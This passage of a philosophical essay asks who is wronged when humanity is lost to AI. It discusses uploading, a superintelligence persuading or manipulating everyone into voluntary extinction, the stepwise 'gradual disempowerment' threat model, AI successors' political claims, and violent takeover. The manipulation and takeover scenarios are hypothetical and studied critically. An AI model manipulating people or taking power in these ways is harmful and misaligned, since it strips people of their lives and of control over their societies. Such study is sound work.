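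An upload would have a stronger case than either. Uploading means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer that imitates what the brain did. If it works, the upload keeps the person's memories, values and consciousness. Finneron-Burns nevertheless thinks humanity would end if everyone uploaded, because her definition of humanity includes human bodies. She concludes in *‘Humanity’* that it is "no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humans to go extinct. That is hard to accept. If your grandmother uploaded and still phoned you every Sunday, you wouldn't grieve as you would if she had died, and a world full of such people seems much better than an empty one.

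An uploaded person might not be conscious. The upload would claim to be conscious either way, because it would imitate the brain of someone who used to say so. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared as a "Disneyland with no children". If everyone uploaded and none of the uploads were conscious, no conscious person would be left to discover the mistake.

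### Extinction by persuasion

Torres compares how different moral views would judge extinction by a superintelligence. In one scenario, the AI convinces everyone of David Benatar's view that being born is always a harm. People stop having children, and humanity dies out within 120 years without the AI killing anyone.

People who hold an equivalence view, on which extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, would not object to an AI persuading humanity to choose extinction, as long as it used good arguments and coerced nobody. Those who think extinction involves a further loss would regard the outcome as a colossal tragedy even though people chose it. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome it.

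If an AI killed everyone, nearly all theorists of human extinction would condemn the killing, but they would disagree about the world without people that followed. Further-loss theorists might think it far worse than the deaths, while pro-extinctionists would think it an improvement. Torres accepts an equivalence view, with qualifications, but adds that the last people might suffer more than the victims of other disasters because they couldn't comfort one another with the thought that humanity would survive.

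It matters a good deal whether the AI persuades people to let humanity end or manipulates them into it. If it could just as easily have convinced them all to have five children, their agreement does little to show that they freely waived any claim. They would have a serious complaint about being manipulated. But they would have the same complaint if the AI had talked them into having five children each, so that complaint can't explain what is lost when humanity ends.

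### Gradual disempowerment

People could also survive but lose control of their societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if no AI system tries to seize power. They point out that people influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without them. A government that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Governments that are funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

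AI could remove this dependence step by step:

1. AI systems do more and more work better and more cheaply than people, and firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't.
2. Wages shrink. They now make up about 60% of American GDP, and they pay for much of what consumers buy, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits. They may give everyone an income, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
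4. Machines replace police officers and soldiers, who might have refused to fire on a crowd.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse any of this.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and be richer than they are today, and elections still take place, but their results have little effect on what happens.

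Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each change reinforces the next, but not how frightened or angry people might organise to stop it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends letting AI agents operate through corporations, and responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

Both points have some force now. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and if the process goes far enough, people will have lost the means of resisting it. The right to vote would not guarantee control either, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki put it, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared."

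### Who loses when people lose control

Losing control could mean that each person loses control over her own life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people becoming "happy slaves" who let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. That would be a serious loss, but it is different from humanity as a whole losing control, because someone can choose her own job, husband and dinner while having no influence over the laws she lives under.

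Individual political rights don't fully explain the loss either. In a country with 40 million voters, one person's vote almost never decides an election, so a voter would lose hardly any influence of her own if elections stopped mattering. She may also have a right to as much say as anyone else, but that right is satisfied if nobody has any. Together, though, the 40 million voters would lose the ability to change their government. This fits Raz's account of collective rights, in which people's small individual stakes add up.

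A collective claim to self-government therefore seems to explain the loss better than a collection of individual rights. But the most obvious holders of such a claim are peoples, such as Norwegians, who govern Norway and could lose control of it. Humanity has never governed the world. It could lose the chance to do so, but the complaint would belong to the people who missed that chance, not to humanity as a whole.

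This claim is also harder to waive than the claims of Glover's last generation. Adults today can give up their own share in governing, but not their children's. Those children will exist, and on Kumar's view they can complain that they were left no control, even if they owe their existence and a comfortable life to the handover.

It is less clear who would be wronging them. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on us. In the gradual case nobody imposes it, and most people only buy the cheaper service or use the better adviser. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegating decisions, which is ordinary, from permanently losing the means to take them back, which is where the danger begins. A city that lets an AI set its bus timetable has given up very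 little. But if officials dismiss everyone capable of checking the AI's budget, and then repeal the law that lets the council overrule it, their successors can blame them.

### What successors could claim

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She can't vote, own property or sign a contract, and the company that made her doesn't let her develop political views. If she has such a mind, she has interests that others can set back and can make her own decisions. She could therefore hold moral claims under both the interest theory and the will theory, whereas humanity as a whole has trouble qualifying under either.

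On the usual view, people who decide not to create an artificial being like Emma wrong nobody, so humanity's claim to continue has no competing claim to outweigh. Once she exists, killing her to prolong humanity would be wrong for the same reason that a nation may not kill foreigners to keep its language alive. But she and others like her couldn't push humans aside just because there were more of them. The Åland Islands have about 30,000 mostly Swedish-speaking people and govern many of their own affairs, although Finland has well over a hundred times as many people. A small human community might have a similar claim to govern itself against an artificial majority.

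Voting is more difficult, because software is easy to copy. If each copy of Emma is a person, eight billion humans could soon share elections with eighty billion artificial voters. Denying them the vote would seem to wrong them, but granting it would end human control by fair means. The only way to avoid this conflict is to decide how to divide power before creating them.

### Four futures compared

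The table shows which grounds support an objection to each of four possible futures. The third column applies only if humanity can hold a claim not to be destroyed.

| Future | Individual claims | A claim of humanity | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary childlessness beside AI successors | No, unless someone manipulated people | Perhaps, if the successors are strangers | Yes, unless the successors continue humanity |
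| Universal uploading | Only if people were misled or pressed into it | Probably not, if uploads are conscious | Probably not, if uploads are conscious |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Yes, held jointly by present and later people | Doubtful | In part |

If AI takes over violently, whoever imposed that risk without permission has infringed everyone's claim not to be killed. Humanity's own claim would also apply most clearly in this case, because the takeover destroys a community that would otherwise have continued. Humanity's final value would be lost too. The machines might go on to produce wonderful science, but that wouldn't restore the particular thing they destroyed, just as a better city on the same site wouldn't restore Venice.

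People who choose not to have children waive their own claims. Their forebears' claims are weaker than in Glover's case, because successors who benefit from earlier sacrifices help make those sacrifices worthwhile. Humanity's claim is uncertain even if the successors are strangers, because people who don't have children only decline to sustain humanity, like someone who disconnects from Thomson's violinist. The clearest objection appeals to humanity's final value, but it is more controversial here than in Glover's case. Shiller would exchange humanity for something he thinks is better, so Frick would need Cohen's full conservatism to object.

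Universal uploading is the least objectionable of the four if it works. People consent, they survive, and their community continues with its memories intact. If uploads aren't conscious, it is among the worst. Everyone dies, humanity ends, and people who trusted a false assurance that they would survive never knowingly waived their claim to life. This is a strong reason to object to uploading everyone, since humanity could survive the mistake if even a few thousand people kept their bodies.

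If people lost control of their societies to AI but still lived comfortably, they could object on their own behalf, so there would be victims even if humanity as a whole held no claim. Humanity would also survive, with its languages, families and music. A claim to keep its potential might cover the case, but it is hard to treat that potential as a single thing that humanity is owed. Humanity's final value supports only part of an objection, since much of what is valuable about humanity would remain. People would lose the responsibility that Jonas prized most, because they could no longer change their societies, even though they could still argue about how to.
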